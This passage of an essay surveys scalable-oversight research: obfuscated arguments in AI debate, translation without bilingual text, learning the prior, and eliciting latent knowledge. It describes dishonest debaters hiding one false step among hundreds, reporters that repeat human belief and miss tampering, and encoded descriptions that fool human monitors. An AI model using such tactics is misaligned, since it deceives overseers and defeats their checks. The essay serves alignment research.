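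### Factoring as an example

Barnes and Christiano's second illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company released as a public challenge. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody has published. The debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater says that it does. A primality test can show that a number is composite (a product of smaller numbers) without finding those smaller numbers. The honest debater runs such a test and supports the result with a two-part proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always identifies composite numbers correctly.

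The dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that the two claims seem equally likely. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. A debater who could always tell which claim was false, whatever the value of X, could factor RSA-2048. The smaller of its two factors has at most 1,024 binary digits, so the debater could find it by repeatedly halving the range where it might lie, which would take about 1,024 answers.

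The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range into smaller intervals and claim that each contains no factor. The honest debater has to admit that any one of these claims is very probably true. The dishonest debater also makes the same complaint as the honest debater, saying that the proof of the primality test must contain a mistake but that it is impossible to say where.

All of this depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved, and AI systems have made rapid progress on mathematical problems in 2026. In September, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gave both factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which Weis had found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. This was the second record for numbers of this kind in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), which still placed RSA-2048 out of reach of ordinary computers. An anonymous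 monitoring site, *Is RSA broken?*, attributes the records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics, and estimates that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 by the same method.

Some discoveries are also unpublished. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the systems or give the methods. Outsiders have had to rely on an advisory that the US National Security Agency issued a few days earlier. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, read it as a warning about 256-bit elliptic curves, which do not rely on factoring, and noted that the agency still accepts RSA as a stopgap. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) infers from this that AI systems have made no progress on factoring.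 The head of the internet company Cloudflare at first told people to assume that RSA was affected (Constantin, 2026, *Prince*), but later advised them only to follow the agency's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). The assumption therefore still holds for RSA-2048 on the public evidence, but the evidence about what the laboratories know is indirect.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in a debate, because the two arguments look very different. The honest debater could point out that a mistake in a fairly short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. The judge should then take the failure to find a mistake as good evidence for the proof, but give little weight to the failure to find a factor. Judges could also refuse to accept arguments of the "no factor in this interval" kind.

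This answer uses a short, general reason that a judge can follow. Barnes and Christiano feared that no such reason would be available for most subjects. Even in mathematics, experts have accepted incorrect proofs for years.

### The physics trees

The more realistic examples came from the physics debates. Barnes and Christiano wrote trees of false arguments about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node in a tree is a question with two answers, one honest and one dishonest. Together, the dishonest answers to the questions below a node should imply the dishonest answer at that node, such as "it speeds up".

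They could see no easy way to find the flaw in these trees except to look at every node. A debater who knew which branch led to the mistake could rule out half the tree at each early fork, but it was unclear which branch that was.

Barnes and Christiano then started to draw trees for the true answers, and these looked no better. Each tree already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. In a tree about three icebergs, only one branch had reached a leaf after more than 20 nodes. They thought the honest debater would probably lose that debate if it came down to one particular node. The honest debater would have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

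The leaves of the honest trees were also hard to judge. At the leaf with the largest disagreement, one debater gave the claim a probability of about 100 percent and the other gave it 96 percent. If the claim is true and a careful layperson feels 97 percent sure of it, the layperson is closer to the dishonest debater. To favour the honest side, judges often had to be at least 99 percent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

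Such small disagreements matter because they compound over many steps. If a conjunctive argument has 60 steps, about the size that the half-drawn trees suggest, and each step independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has a 55 percent chance. If each step has a 96 percent chance, the whole argument has a 9 percent chance. A dishonest debater can therefore make a true conclusion look very unlikely without flatly denying any step.

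Barnes and Christiano saw similar tactics outside the structured rules, both in debates where people wrote freely and in a format where one side explains and the other asks questions. They were less sure how much the tactics helped there, because a dishonest debater who can write freely has many other ways to confuse a judge.

This evidence is suggestive but falls well short of a systematic study. A reader of the 2020 post noticed that in one tree the honest debater had spread doubt equally over all the components, which is what someone would do if they knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw. The reply was that nobody had tested this systematically, and that people might be naturally worse at the strategy than machine learning models would be.

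Barnes told Filan in an interview that the team had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a person could get good at making them with practice. She was pessimistic herself, but she did not think this had established the finding in a way that should persuade other people. Nobody measured how often a second expert failed to find the flaw, or how often a judge was fooled by a finished tree. The logic construction proves that such arguments can exist, and the physics trees make it plausible that people can write them about real subjects.

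### What questioning cannot recover

The rules that Barnes and Christiano had introduced against other kinds of cheating depend on the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is. Barnes told Filan that this was where the "magic" came in. The judge is only guessing and has to rely on what a debater knows, so the rules don't help when neither debater knows where the mistake is.

Suppose the honest debater questions a saved copy of the opponent about the tree with 1,024 leaves. Asked whether leaf 417 is true, the copy can answer "almost certainly", which is sincere and very probably correct. It can answer just as sincerely about every other leaf without contradicting itself, because it lies only about the conclusion. If the honest debater asks about the conclusion, the copy says it is true, and the judge has one debater's word against the other's.

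The penalty for choosing the next topic now works against the honest debater, who would incur it up to ten times in this tree for a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf. A sensible honest debater declines to incur it, and the debate ends early, just as it would if there were no error to find.

Conditional answers let the honest debater state that A and A ⇒ F cannot both be true. This is only a more precise claim that the opponent is wrong somewhere, and the judge would have to know already that F is false to see that the claim is right.

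The same limit applies to a person who asks an AI to explain V. Questions can reveal what the AI is concealing, or where it has used a word in two senses, but they cannot reveal the location of an error if the AI does not know it. And because the building procedure works for any answer, true or false, an AI that has learned to produce accounts that survive questioning might use it without checking whether the account is true.

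### From PSPACE to MA

Irving and colleagues' PSPACE theorem and the later NEXP claim both assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real debater has. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that an AI could compensate by representing problems cleverly, so that it could unpack only the relevant part of a huge argument for the judge.

They concluded instead that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. In complexity theory terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of problems the judge can decide from PSPACE to a class called MA.

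MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, writes a single proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may toss coins, for example to decide which parts to examine. For a problem in MA, some proof will very probably convince Arthur if the answer is yes, and every proof will very probably fail if the answer is no. MA is close to NP, the class of problems in which the judge hears one statement and checks it. It lies inside PSPACE and is probably much smaller, so limiting the debaters removes nearly all the power that a longer exchange seemed to add.

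The loss is largest for long arguments. Forty rounds of halving correspond to a tree with about a trillion leaves. A debater who always knows which half contains the error can find it in forty rounds, but one who doesn't know has to search the leaves. A debater who can search a million leaves can cover only a twenty-round tree.

One reader proposed getting around the problem by having each side write out its whole argument before the debate, in language the judge can understand, and read the other's. During the debate, each side may quote short passages from the opponent's argument. The honest debater should then be able to find either a contradiction or an unsupported statement, and an opponent who says the statement is supported has to quote the support.

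The reply accepted that this works and added that it was close to how one would run debates in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough for the debaters to write down, and its running time grows with the argument's length, so it is again limited to the complexity class MA.

Barnes and Christiano thought that being confined to MA had caused serious problems in their debates between people and might do the same for AI systems, though they admitted that this complaint might sound academic. Debate might still let people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used to train the model. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small enough or robust enough.

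The difficulty also affects iterated amplification, a related method that Christiano devised, in which a model learns to answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones and combining the answers. An unhelpful split can contain questions that the model does not know how to answer. Barnes and Christiano told another reader that a tree of questions built from such splits, ending in a wrong answer, can't always be distinguished from a good tree ending in a right one without unpacking the whole tree.

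Debate protocols from 2023 onwards are designed to reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments by restricting the arguments debaters may use or by changing what the honest debater has to show.

### Debating whether an argument is suspicious

Another reader suggested that when an argument looks as if it was built to hide an error, the honest debater should shift the debate from the individual steps to whether the argument was built that way. This would settle the factoring example, where the honest debater can explain in a few sentences why a failure to find factors proves nothing.

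The reply called this the obvious next step, but doubted that the honest debater could usually make the case. A physicist may distrust an argument only because, after many similar problems, one way of setting them up feels messy and another feels clean. Debate handles this kind of knowledge badly because it comes from experience that the judge lacks. Even if every expert in the field finds an argument suspicious, the dishonest debater can safely use it as long as those experts cannot explain their suspicion to the judge.

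How far a judge can follow an argument also depends on its subject. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might strike her as a bit fishy if it worked through all the forces when using energy would have been simpler. She said she would have no idea what a reasonable strategy looks like in quantum physics. Somebody judging an argument about V would have the same problem. An AI that has worked with thousands of internal variables might find the case for the patient account strangely roundabout, but the judge has never seen a similar argument to compare it with.

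## Why an account of a learned concept is exposed to the problem

In 2020, Christiano described a case in which everything a model knows about a subject comes from patterns in data. Suppose that developers have plenty of English text and plenty of text in an alien language, which he called Klingon, but no bilingual text, and nobody speaks both languages. They train one language model on all of it until the model is fluent in both. The model should be able to translate Klingon into English, but it is unclear how to train it to do so when nobody can tell a good translation from a bad one.

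An internal variable such as V presents the same difficulty. The hypothetical hospital's network was trained on the outcomes of many patients, but its training data never paired V with a description in human terms.

### A dispute over one word

Developers often train language models by having people compare two answers and reward the better one. A rater who knows no Klingon can only reward the translation that sounds more plausible in English. Debate should help because one debater can point out the other's mistakes. Christiano imagined two debaters who disagree about whether the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success".

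In the debate about prime numbers, Alice could split her claim into claims about shorter ranges, which were easier to check, but there is no obvious way to split a claim about "qapla". The debaters can show the judge passages that contain the word, but each passage is weak evidence. If each passage is 5 percent more probable under one meaning than the other, an undecided judge needs 95 independent passages, all favouring the same meaning, to become 99 percent sure.

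The judge also has to understand the rest of each passage. Suppose a captain says "qapla" on coming home with three of something, and the judge doesn't know the word for what the captain brought. If that word means "captured ships", the passage favours "great success" as the meaning of "qapla", and if it means "wounds", the passage probably doesn't. The debaters may disagree about that word too, and the evidence for its meaning is another set of passages, some of which contain "qapla". Each disputed word leads to others that are just as hard to settle, so the argument never gets down to small claims.

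The honest debater may not even be able to find the passages. Someone who speaks Spanish and English knows what a word means without remembering the conversations in which they learned it. A language model can likewise have an accurate sense of a word without being able to list the documents it learned the word from.

Some words will have no English equivalent. Christiano wanted a model to do its best in such cases, for example by explaining that a word refers to a small animal, perhaps a bit like a frog, and admitting that it is unsure. V could also lack an English equivalent. The hospital's researchers happened to think of the patient account and the chart account, but the best description of V might be neither.

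### What an expert knows and what an expert can argue

Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something: by reasoning step by step, and by learning from data and generalising. Debate checks the first kind of knowledge. They thought experts are justified in being 90 percent confident far more often than they can, in a reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence in which a layperson can verify every step.

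They attributed the gap to the expert's concepts. An expert can give another expert a short argument because both have the same sophisticated concepts. An argument for a layperson has to do without those concepts, so it is much longer and structured differently. The expert may also trust the concepts from experience and have no argument for them from simpler principles.

Suppose an experienced nurse, who is usually right about such things, says that a patient is getting worse. When a layperson asks why, the nurse writes down forty claims about the patient's skin colour, breathing and posture, each comparing him with other patients. She didn't make those comparisons when she looked at him. If one of the claims is false, she may be no better than anyone else at finding it, because her skill is in judging patients, not in checking a list of comparisons.

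Barnes and Christiano describe when this gap becomes a problem for debate. The model must have learned concepts that let it answer the question quickly, and it must be possible to build false arguments whose flaws those concepts don't help to find. The honest side must also lack a good reply. Every argument that people can follow may be so unwieldy that the model could not find an error in it either. Or there may be an argument that matches the model's concepts closely enough for it to find any error, but the model cannot convince the judge of this.

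All of these conditions could hold for V. An AI might recognise at once that V follows the charts, just as the nurse recognises a failing patient, while the judge needs a long explanation.

### An invented account of V with 256 leaves

Suppose the chart account is true in the invented hospital, but a dishonest debater defends the patient account by explaining V through other internal variables. The debater claims that V combines four variables that stand for failing circulation, failing breathing, infection and confusion. The judge cannot check this claim because the meaning of each of those variables is also in question. So the debater explains each one through four more, and continues until the explanation has four levels and 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 leaves. One leaf might be "this variable is high when the oxygen reading falls twice within ten minutes", which the judge can test against the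 log.

Suppose that 255 of the leaves are correct and one is wrong. In the wrong one, the debater translates a variable as "breathing has become laboured", but the variable tracks whether staff have recorded any concern about the patient. The two go together in nearly every chart. If the network multiplies all the other signals by this variable, V stays low whenever staff have recorded no concern, however ill the patient is.

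A judge who asks about 20 of the 256 leaves at random has about an 8 percent chance of asking about the one that is wrong. Even then, the judge might accept it, since it fits almost all the charts. The honest debater can do no better than the judge if its knowledge that V follows the charts comes from V's overall behaviour.

This example is an illustration, and its numbers favour the dishonest debater in some ways and the judge in others. A judge could check all 256 leaves in an afternoon, but splitting into ten variables at each of six levels would give a million leaves.

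The more serious weakness is the assumption that there is only one error. A wrong translation may cause many errors because networks reuse their variables. The variable mistranslated as "laboured breathing" could appear in many branches of the account. If it made 26 of the 256 leaves wrong, 20 random questions would have an 89 percent chance of reaching at least one of them. An account of V is therefore exposed to the 2020 problem only if the errors in a false translation can be few or hard to notice.

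### Keeping a false translation consistent

There is a good argument that it usually cannot. A debater defending a false claim about an iceberg can choose new subclaims freely, but one who says that "qapla" means "minor success" has to give it that meaning everywhere. If Klingons shout the word after conquering a planet, the debater must claim that Klingons consider this a small achievement, or that the word for "conquer" means something milder. Either claim changes the meaning of many other passages, which then need explaining too. A truthful debater doesn't have this problem, because the passages came from people who used the words with their real meanings.

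Barnes later counted translation by a model trained on monolingual text among the worst cases for debate, but thought it might still be hard to construct a lie that would not soon contradict itself. She also pointed out that an obfuscated argument has to spread the probability of error over many leaves. This is easy when the question is about prime factors, but it may often be hard for other questions, and people may be able to tell when it is hard.

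The same would apply to V. If the network uses the supposed "laboured breathing" variable to predict both which patients will need a ventilator and how often nurses will visit, one translation has to make sense of both uses. The more uses a variable has, the more chances a false translation has to look absurd.

### A theory of translation without bilingual text

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues studied this argument mathematically in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022). They wanted to know whether people could learn to translate the communication of animals such as sperm whales, for which there is no bilingual text either.

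For example, given three Welsh sentences and four English ones about which animals eat which, a reader can work out the Welsh vocabulary from the pattern of words alone. One of the Welsh sentences is "bwytaodd siarc siarc". The only English sentence that repeats a word is "sharks eat sharks", so "siarc" probably means "shark". The word "bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, as "eat" is in every English one. "Eog" is the only other word that occurs with "siarc", and "salmon" is the only other animal in a sentence with "sharks", so these two probably match.

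The theory assumes that a correct translator exists. For whales, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid who is fluent in both languages. If the whales discuss something English has no words for, she might translate it as "something about echolocation". A translation counts as an error when it differs from hers.

A learner has m untranslated texts x₁, …, xₘ, a family Θ of possible translators, and a prior ρ that gives each English text a probability according to how plausible it is as a translation. The learner chooses the translator f in Θ whose translations are the most plausible as a group, which is the one that maximizes the product ρ(f(x₁)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ)). The method requires that Θ contain the correct translator and that the correct translations never have zero probability under ρ.

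The learner can rule out bad translators because some texts are nonsense in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". In one of the two models, a random fraction α of all texts is nonsense. A translator that is wrong about a fraction ε of the texts then has a chance of about αε of producing nonsense on each text, so the chance that it produces none over m texts is at most about e^(−αεm). With enough texts, the learner can rule out every translator in the family that has a high error rate.

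Their theorem makes this precise. If the language has |T| different texts and the family has |Θ| translators, then with 99 percent probability the chosen translator has an error rate of at most

(6/α) × max(1/m, 16/|T|) × ln(600 |Θ|).

For example, with a language of a million texts, 100,000 samples, a million candidate translators and α = 0.1, the bound on the error rate is about 1.9 percent. The bound depends heavily on the number of candidates. If they included every possible way of matching a million texts to a million translations, the formula would give more than 12,000, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

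Their second model represents each language as a graph of facts, such as which animal eats which. It has a more surprising result. If each item has d connections on average, n is the number of items in the English graph, r is the number in the other, and α now measures how far the two graphs agree, the error rate is at most of the order of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m).

Only the second term shrinks as the learner collects more text. The first term shrinks when the language has more connections, so a complex language is easier to translate than a simple one. If the agreement is halved, the learner needs four times as many connections to keep the first term the same. This is encouraging for V, since a large network has a great many variables and connections.

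Goldwasser and colleagues tested both models on artificial languages and found the pattern they had predicted. They also used GPT-3 to show how a false translation gets caught in a "web of deceit". The true translation's opening paragraph, which mentioned a reef, and the false one's, which mentioned an ocean basin, were about equally probable on their own. The true translation's next paragraph mentioned many sea turtles at the reef. Adding it to both openings gave the true text a probability of about 10⁻²² and the false text about 10⁻²⁶. Changing "reef" to "basin" throughout raised the false text's probability only to about 10⁻²⁵, presumably because GPT-3 had learned that turtles do not live at the bottom of the ocean. The liar could replace the turtles too, but would then have to change whatever depends on them.

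### Near-misses that consistency does not catch

The theorem limits a translator's average error rate, and the patient account of V is rarely wrong. Suppose that one in a thousand readings of V comes from a patient who is deteriorating without any record of it. The patient account is wrong only about these patients, the ones for whom the hospital wanted an alarm, so its error rate is 0.1 percent, well below the 1.9 percent that the theorem allows in the example above.

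These errors also produce few contradictions. A low V that the patient account translates as "not deteriorating" looks absurd only if the hospital later finds out that the patient was very ill. If it finds out about one missed case in ten, there is one contradiction in every 10,000 readings. A debater who defends the patient account can correctly say that every alarm misses a few patients.

Some false translations produce no contradictions. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of swapping "left" and "right" throughout a language. The swap makes very few texts implausible, so a learner would need a bilingual speaker or other outside evidence to notice it. They say the swap does little harm if one regards the two words as similar in meaning. But it would matter a great deal to somebody following directions. They also raise the possibility that two beings could communicate through an erroneous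 translator and both find the conversation natural.

The theory also assumes that nobody designs the false translations to fit the test. In a simplified version of their model, Goldwasser and colleagues fix the family of translators first and then choose the plausible texts at random. They note that this order matters, because an adversary who already knew which texts were plausible could shuffle them to produce a translation that was badly wrong but exactly as plausible as the true one. A dishonest debater who knows what the judge finds plausible has the same advantage. The judge could rule out random shuffles, which take very long to describe, by insisting on a short dictionary, but this would not help the judge choose between the patient account and the chart account, which are equally short.

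The bounds also leave out the work of finding the best translator. They guarantee that the texts contain enough information, but using it may take an impractical amount of computation. The obfuscated arguments of 2020 also depend on limited computation, since a debater with unlimited computation would find the error in them at once.

Consistency therefore protects well against wild mistranslations but poorly against close ones. The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe reports what a person would believe given the visible evidence. It is a particularly troublesome close mistranslation, because a person's beliefs can be consistent and still wrong.

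### Learning the prior

For the Klingon problem, Christiano hoped to use a method he had called learning the prior. Barnes later explained a simplified version called imitative generalisation. Developers train a helper model to explain Klingon phrases. A person who knows no Klingon reads a passage with the helper's explanations and guesses the next word. The developers adjust the helper so that people guess better. At the end, a person uses the same helper to judge proposed translations, and these judgments train the translator.

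This avoids the difficulty the debaters had with "qapla", because the person says what an explanation implies about one passage at a time instead of weighing 95 passages against each other. The method then adds up the results over as many passages as the developers have.

In general, the helper's explanations form a text Z, and the data D consist of questions x with known answers y. The method looks for the Z with the highest value of

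log Prior(Z) + the sum over D of log P(y | x, Z).

Prior(Z) is how plausible people find Z before seeing the data, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability they give to the right answer if they assume Z is true. People cannot read millions of passages, so a model learns to imitate their answers. It only has to do this for the kinds of questions it was trained on, not unfamiliar ones.

Barnes's example is a collection of dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. One possible Z describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf. Another describes it as whatever appears in a photograph with many white pixels in the lower half. Both fit the labelled photographs equally well, but people find the first far more plausible and can use it to recognise a husky on grass, which a neural network trained in the ordinary way might miss.

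Rewarding an AI for accurate predictions and penalising it for suspicious explanations would not force it to base its predictions on the explanations it gives. In learning the prior, by contrast, people make the predictions from the explanation, so an explanation that doesn't help them predict gets no reward.

### Wrong explanations that predict well

A reader of Christiano's post asked what would stop the helper from giving spurious explanations. Suppose a Klingon text is a list of fruit and the next word means "pineapple". The helper could give the next word, or it could say that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. The second answer would lead a person to the right word even though the text contains no such description.

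The prior is supposed to prevent this. In an invented text of a million words, written in a language with a vocabulary of 20,000, a person with no help might give each next word a probability of 1 in 20,000. With a good dictionary, the person gives the right word a probability of 1 in 100. If each dictionary entry has a prior probability of 1 in 20,000, the scores in natural logarithms are roughly as follows.

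| The helper's text Z | Log prior | Log probability of the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −9.9 million | −9.9 million |
| A list of every next word | −9.9 million | 0 | −9.9 million |
| A correct dictionary | −0.2 million | −4.6 million | −4.8 million |
| The dictionary with "left" and "right" exchanged | −0.2 million | about −4.6 million | about −4.8 million |

A list of answers has no advantage, because it is as improbable beforehand as the data it predicts. The dictionary does better because people use each entry many times. But this works only if people judge the prior correctly. Christiano said that without a correct prior the helper could be another copy of the model that speaks Klingon, and he called the idea a vague hope. A more optimistic reply to another reader suggested that a crude prior, under which the helper should mostly explain what terms mean, might be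 enough for translation. That prior would exclude the list of answers, but it would not distinguish between the last two rows of the table.

Published work has tested parts of the idea. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), a language model proposed concepts in words, such as "prime numbers less than 30", and the method weighted each proposal by a prior and by its fit to the examples. Fitting the prior to human judgments made the method generalise more like people and improved its average accuracy. This supports using a human prior, but the concepts were small ones that people already understood, so the study didn't test whether the method can find concepts that people lack.

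*WorldLLM* (2025) reports a less encouraging result. One model wrote hypotheses about a text-based game, and another used them to predict what would happen next. Some hypotheses were abstract and mentioned animals that the game does not contain, which is a sign of generalising. But most included examples of events from the game. These examples greatly improved the second model's predictions, though they made it much worse at generalising. Including examples is a milder form of giving the next word, and it happened without a dishonest debater.

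Anthropic's method for describing activations, in which a second model reconstructs an activation from the first model's description, also scores explanations by their usefulness to a reader. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that this score cannot show whether the words have their ordinary meanings. Let E be the model that writes the description, R the model that reads it, and σ any consistent exchange of texts, such as one that swaps "trademark" and "copyright". If E applies the exchange and R reverses it, then

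(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ E) = R ∘ E,

so every reconstruction is the same as before, while a person who reads the description is misled. Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started such a pair of models off with implausible descriptions. After training, the reconstructions captured 68 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 percent for the standard version, although only 0.7 percent of the claims were plausible, compared with 7.6 percent.

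Learning the prior is better protected against private codes because its reader is either a person or a model that trains alongside the helper but learns only to match people's judgments, not the answers in the data. It is less well protected against a false statement in plain English that leads to the right predictions. Denamganaï notes that the training in Anthropic's method doesn't require a description to rule out a similar but false account. Learning the prior does compare explanations with each other, but only on the available data.

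Christiano suggested that Z might be as long as a library, with two models debating what it implies for each question and quoting short passages to a judge. A dishonest debater could then use an obfuscated argument about what Z implies, so the method would need a solution to the problem it was meant to avoid.

Barnes discussed another version in which Z is a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". Each note is a concept translation. Somebody could label a snow detector as a husky detector without making the predictions worse, but a person who saw that ears, tail and fur had no effect on it would find the label implausible. In the invented hospital, a person could reject the patient account in the same way on seeing that nothing raises V without the variable translated as "laboured breathing". But the person would have to know that this variable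 really tracks the staff's records, and its translation is the one wrong leaf among the 256.

If the person does not know this, the choice depends only on the prior. The two accounts of V fit the ten thousand charted cases equally well, so the data add the same amount to both scores. A doctor might think a variable that predicts intensive care is more likely to track the patient's body. An engineer who has seen many networks learn shortcuts might find the chart account more likely. Each would end up with the account they already thought more plausible.

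## Telling a faithful translation from one that repeats human belief

To settle their disagreement about V, the doctor and the engineer need cases where the two accounts differ and somebody knows the right answer. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues asked whether developers can train an AI to report what it has worked out even when people cannot supply such cases. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means that the knowledge shapes the AI's predictions without appearing in them.

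### A vault with a camera

In the example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating many devices that people do not know how to use together. It relies on a predictor, which takes the beginning of a video from the vault's camera and a planned series of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. People cannot follow most of the plans, but they can watch a predicted video and say whether they like how it ends. The AI searches for plans whose predicted videos people would approve of.

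A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera also produces a good video. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would still work against plans sophisticated enough to fool any set of sensors.

The proposal starts from the idea that the predictor's internal calculations must already include what happens. If a thief takes the diamond and the predictor correctly predicts that the video will still show it, these calculations must somehow include the tampering. The proposal therefore adds a reporter, a second output that uses the calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

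To train the reporter, developers let a weak AI run the vault. Its plans are simple, and anyone can see when it tampers with the camera. People watch the camera's videos and answer questions about them, and training rewards the reporter for giving the same answers. The developers hope the reporter will still answer correctly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

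Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the values of the predictor's variables into values of the variables that people use, and reports what a person should believe. The human simulator ignores most of the predictor's variables. It works out what a person would believe after seeing only the plan and the video, and reports that.

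| Is the diamond on the pedestal? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is, and the camera works | yes | yes | yes |
| It is gone, and the video shows the theft | no | no | yes |
| It is gone, and the video still shows a diamond | no | yes | no |

When the labels are correct, the two reporters get the same score in training, so the score gives no reason to expect either one over the other. But if people mislabel a case, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores higher. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because they wanted to know whether training could fail even with perfect labels.

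They worked by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that method produces a bad reporter. The world does not have to be likely, so their counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would. The failure does have to be clear-cut. The question must be about something concrete, the reporter's answer must be plainly wrong, and the predictor's own success must depend on the right answer.

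### The two accounts of V as reporters

Suppose the invented hospital builds a reporter that answers "Is this patient deteriorating?" by reading V. The reporter is a direct translator if the patient account is true, but if the chart account is true, it repeats what staff believe, even though it gets its answer from inside the model. Christiano and colleagues mention the same danger for the vault, where a researcher looking for a "diamond" neuron might find one that stands for "a human thinks there is a diamond".

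If the chart account is right, the model may still have information about the patients nobody is watching, because it was trained on who later needed intensive care. If it predicts intensive care for a patient whose V is low, the information must come from other variables, which a direct translator would have to read.

The ambiguity also affects questions about V itself. An AI that explains V could describe V's role in the model's calculations, or it could give the account a careful researcher would reach after studying ten thousand charted cases. These two answers are the same for every variable researchers already understand.

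### Three ways to get better labels

The natural remedy is to find correct labels for cases that would fool an ordinary observer. For example, a trusted person could run the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then say what really happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has exploited them, and wrongly concludes that the camera is fine, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong too.

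A reporter could instead imitate a tireless observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would match every label the operator can give, but it would still fail if the AI used a physical effect in transistors that no person knows about. A hospital that asked specialists to relabel its old cases might likewise get a reporter that imitates specialists.

The second way is to use AI to improve people's understanding. AI assistants propose hypotheses, design experiments and explain the results, while debate or amplification keeps them honest. A person who has learned from them then runs the vault and labels the results. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants do science well and describe it honestly. They mention obfuscated arguments only in a footnote, among the obstacles Christiano had already explored. He had come to think that the most severe difficulties would remain even if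 debate worked.

Their counterexample is that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science. Training can keep any change that improves the predictions, whereas people must change their minds through arguments and experiments they can follow. A future network that predicts how proteins fold might take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want honest reporting to add only a little to the compute needed for training, because otherwise developers would have a reason to do without it. Within that limit, the predictor may use facts that even the best-assisted person has not learned. A reporter that gives this person's opinion would pass every test but miss a theft that depends on one of those facts.

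The third way avoids science. People adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, and they do this through "learning the prior", the method Christiano had hoped would solve the Klingon problem. Debate could be used here too. The debaters would propose whole models and the judge would score them against the data, although a single move would be about as large as the debater's own network.

This fails if the best model has no place for the things people care about. A person who adopts it might predict every frame of the video but still not know what its variables mean, and so be unable to say whether there is a diamond. Or the word "diamond" might come to refer to something else, which is worse if the person does not notice. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to aliens sending us the code for a simulation of our universe. People could run and inspect the code, and the right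 match between its parts and everyday objects might be obvious once they found it. But nobody could say in advance how to recognise a correct match for any code the aliens might send.

### When debate works and the judge is still stuck

Even a debate without obfuscated arguments can leave the judge unable to settle the decisive point. Suppose the honest AI debater at the hospital says that the patient in bed 12 is deteriorating and that nobody has recorded it. The judge has no large tree of arguments to search, because the debaters disagree about one patient. But the AI's reason is a pattern across forty signals that no medical concept describes. The judge reads the chart, finds nothing alarming, and cannot tell which debater is right.

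Obfuscated arguments and claims that the judge cannot settle can also make each other worse. Christiano and colleagues assume that people have the best understanding a perfect debate could provide. If obfuscated arguments limit debate to cases that are small or robust, people learn less, and the judge cannot settle disputes about more patients like the one in bed 12. To win such a dispute, the honest debater would have to teach the judge a new concept, perhaps through hundreds of subclaims about how the forty signals behave together. The dishonest debater can teach a rival concept in the same way, but with one false subclaim among the hundreds. The honest debater cannot find it, and a judge new to both concepts might not see that it is false even after reading it.

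### The impossibility theorem of 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show what affects what. A diagram contains facts about the world, the AI's decisions, and the score the AI receives.

In the main example, an AI reads a weather report and answers questions about the weather. The sunshine, Y, affects the temperature, rainfall and wind in the report. The AI sees these measurements and gives an answer, D, which affects its score, U. Developers can base the score only on what they observe, and nobody has measured the sunshine, so no arrow runs from Y to U.

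A change of circumstances, such as reports from a hotter country or a jammed wind gauge, counts as a new distribution. An agent is a rule that assigns a way of answering to each distribution. It is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected score on each one.

The definition of honesty refers to the agent's own model of the world. If the agent observes o, the answer y to a question about Y is honest when

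Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

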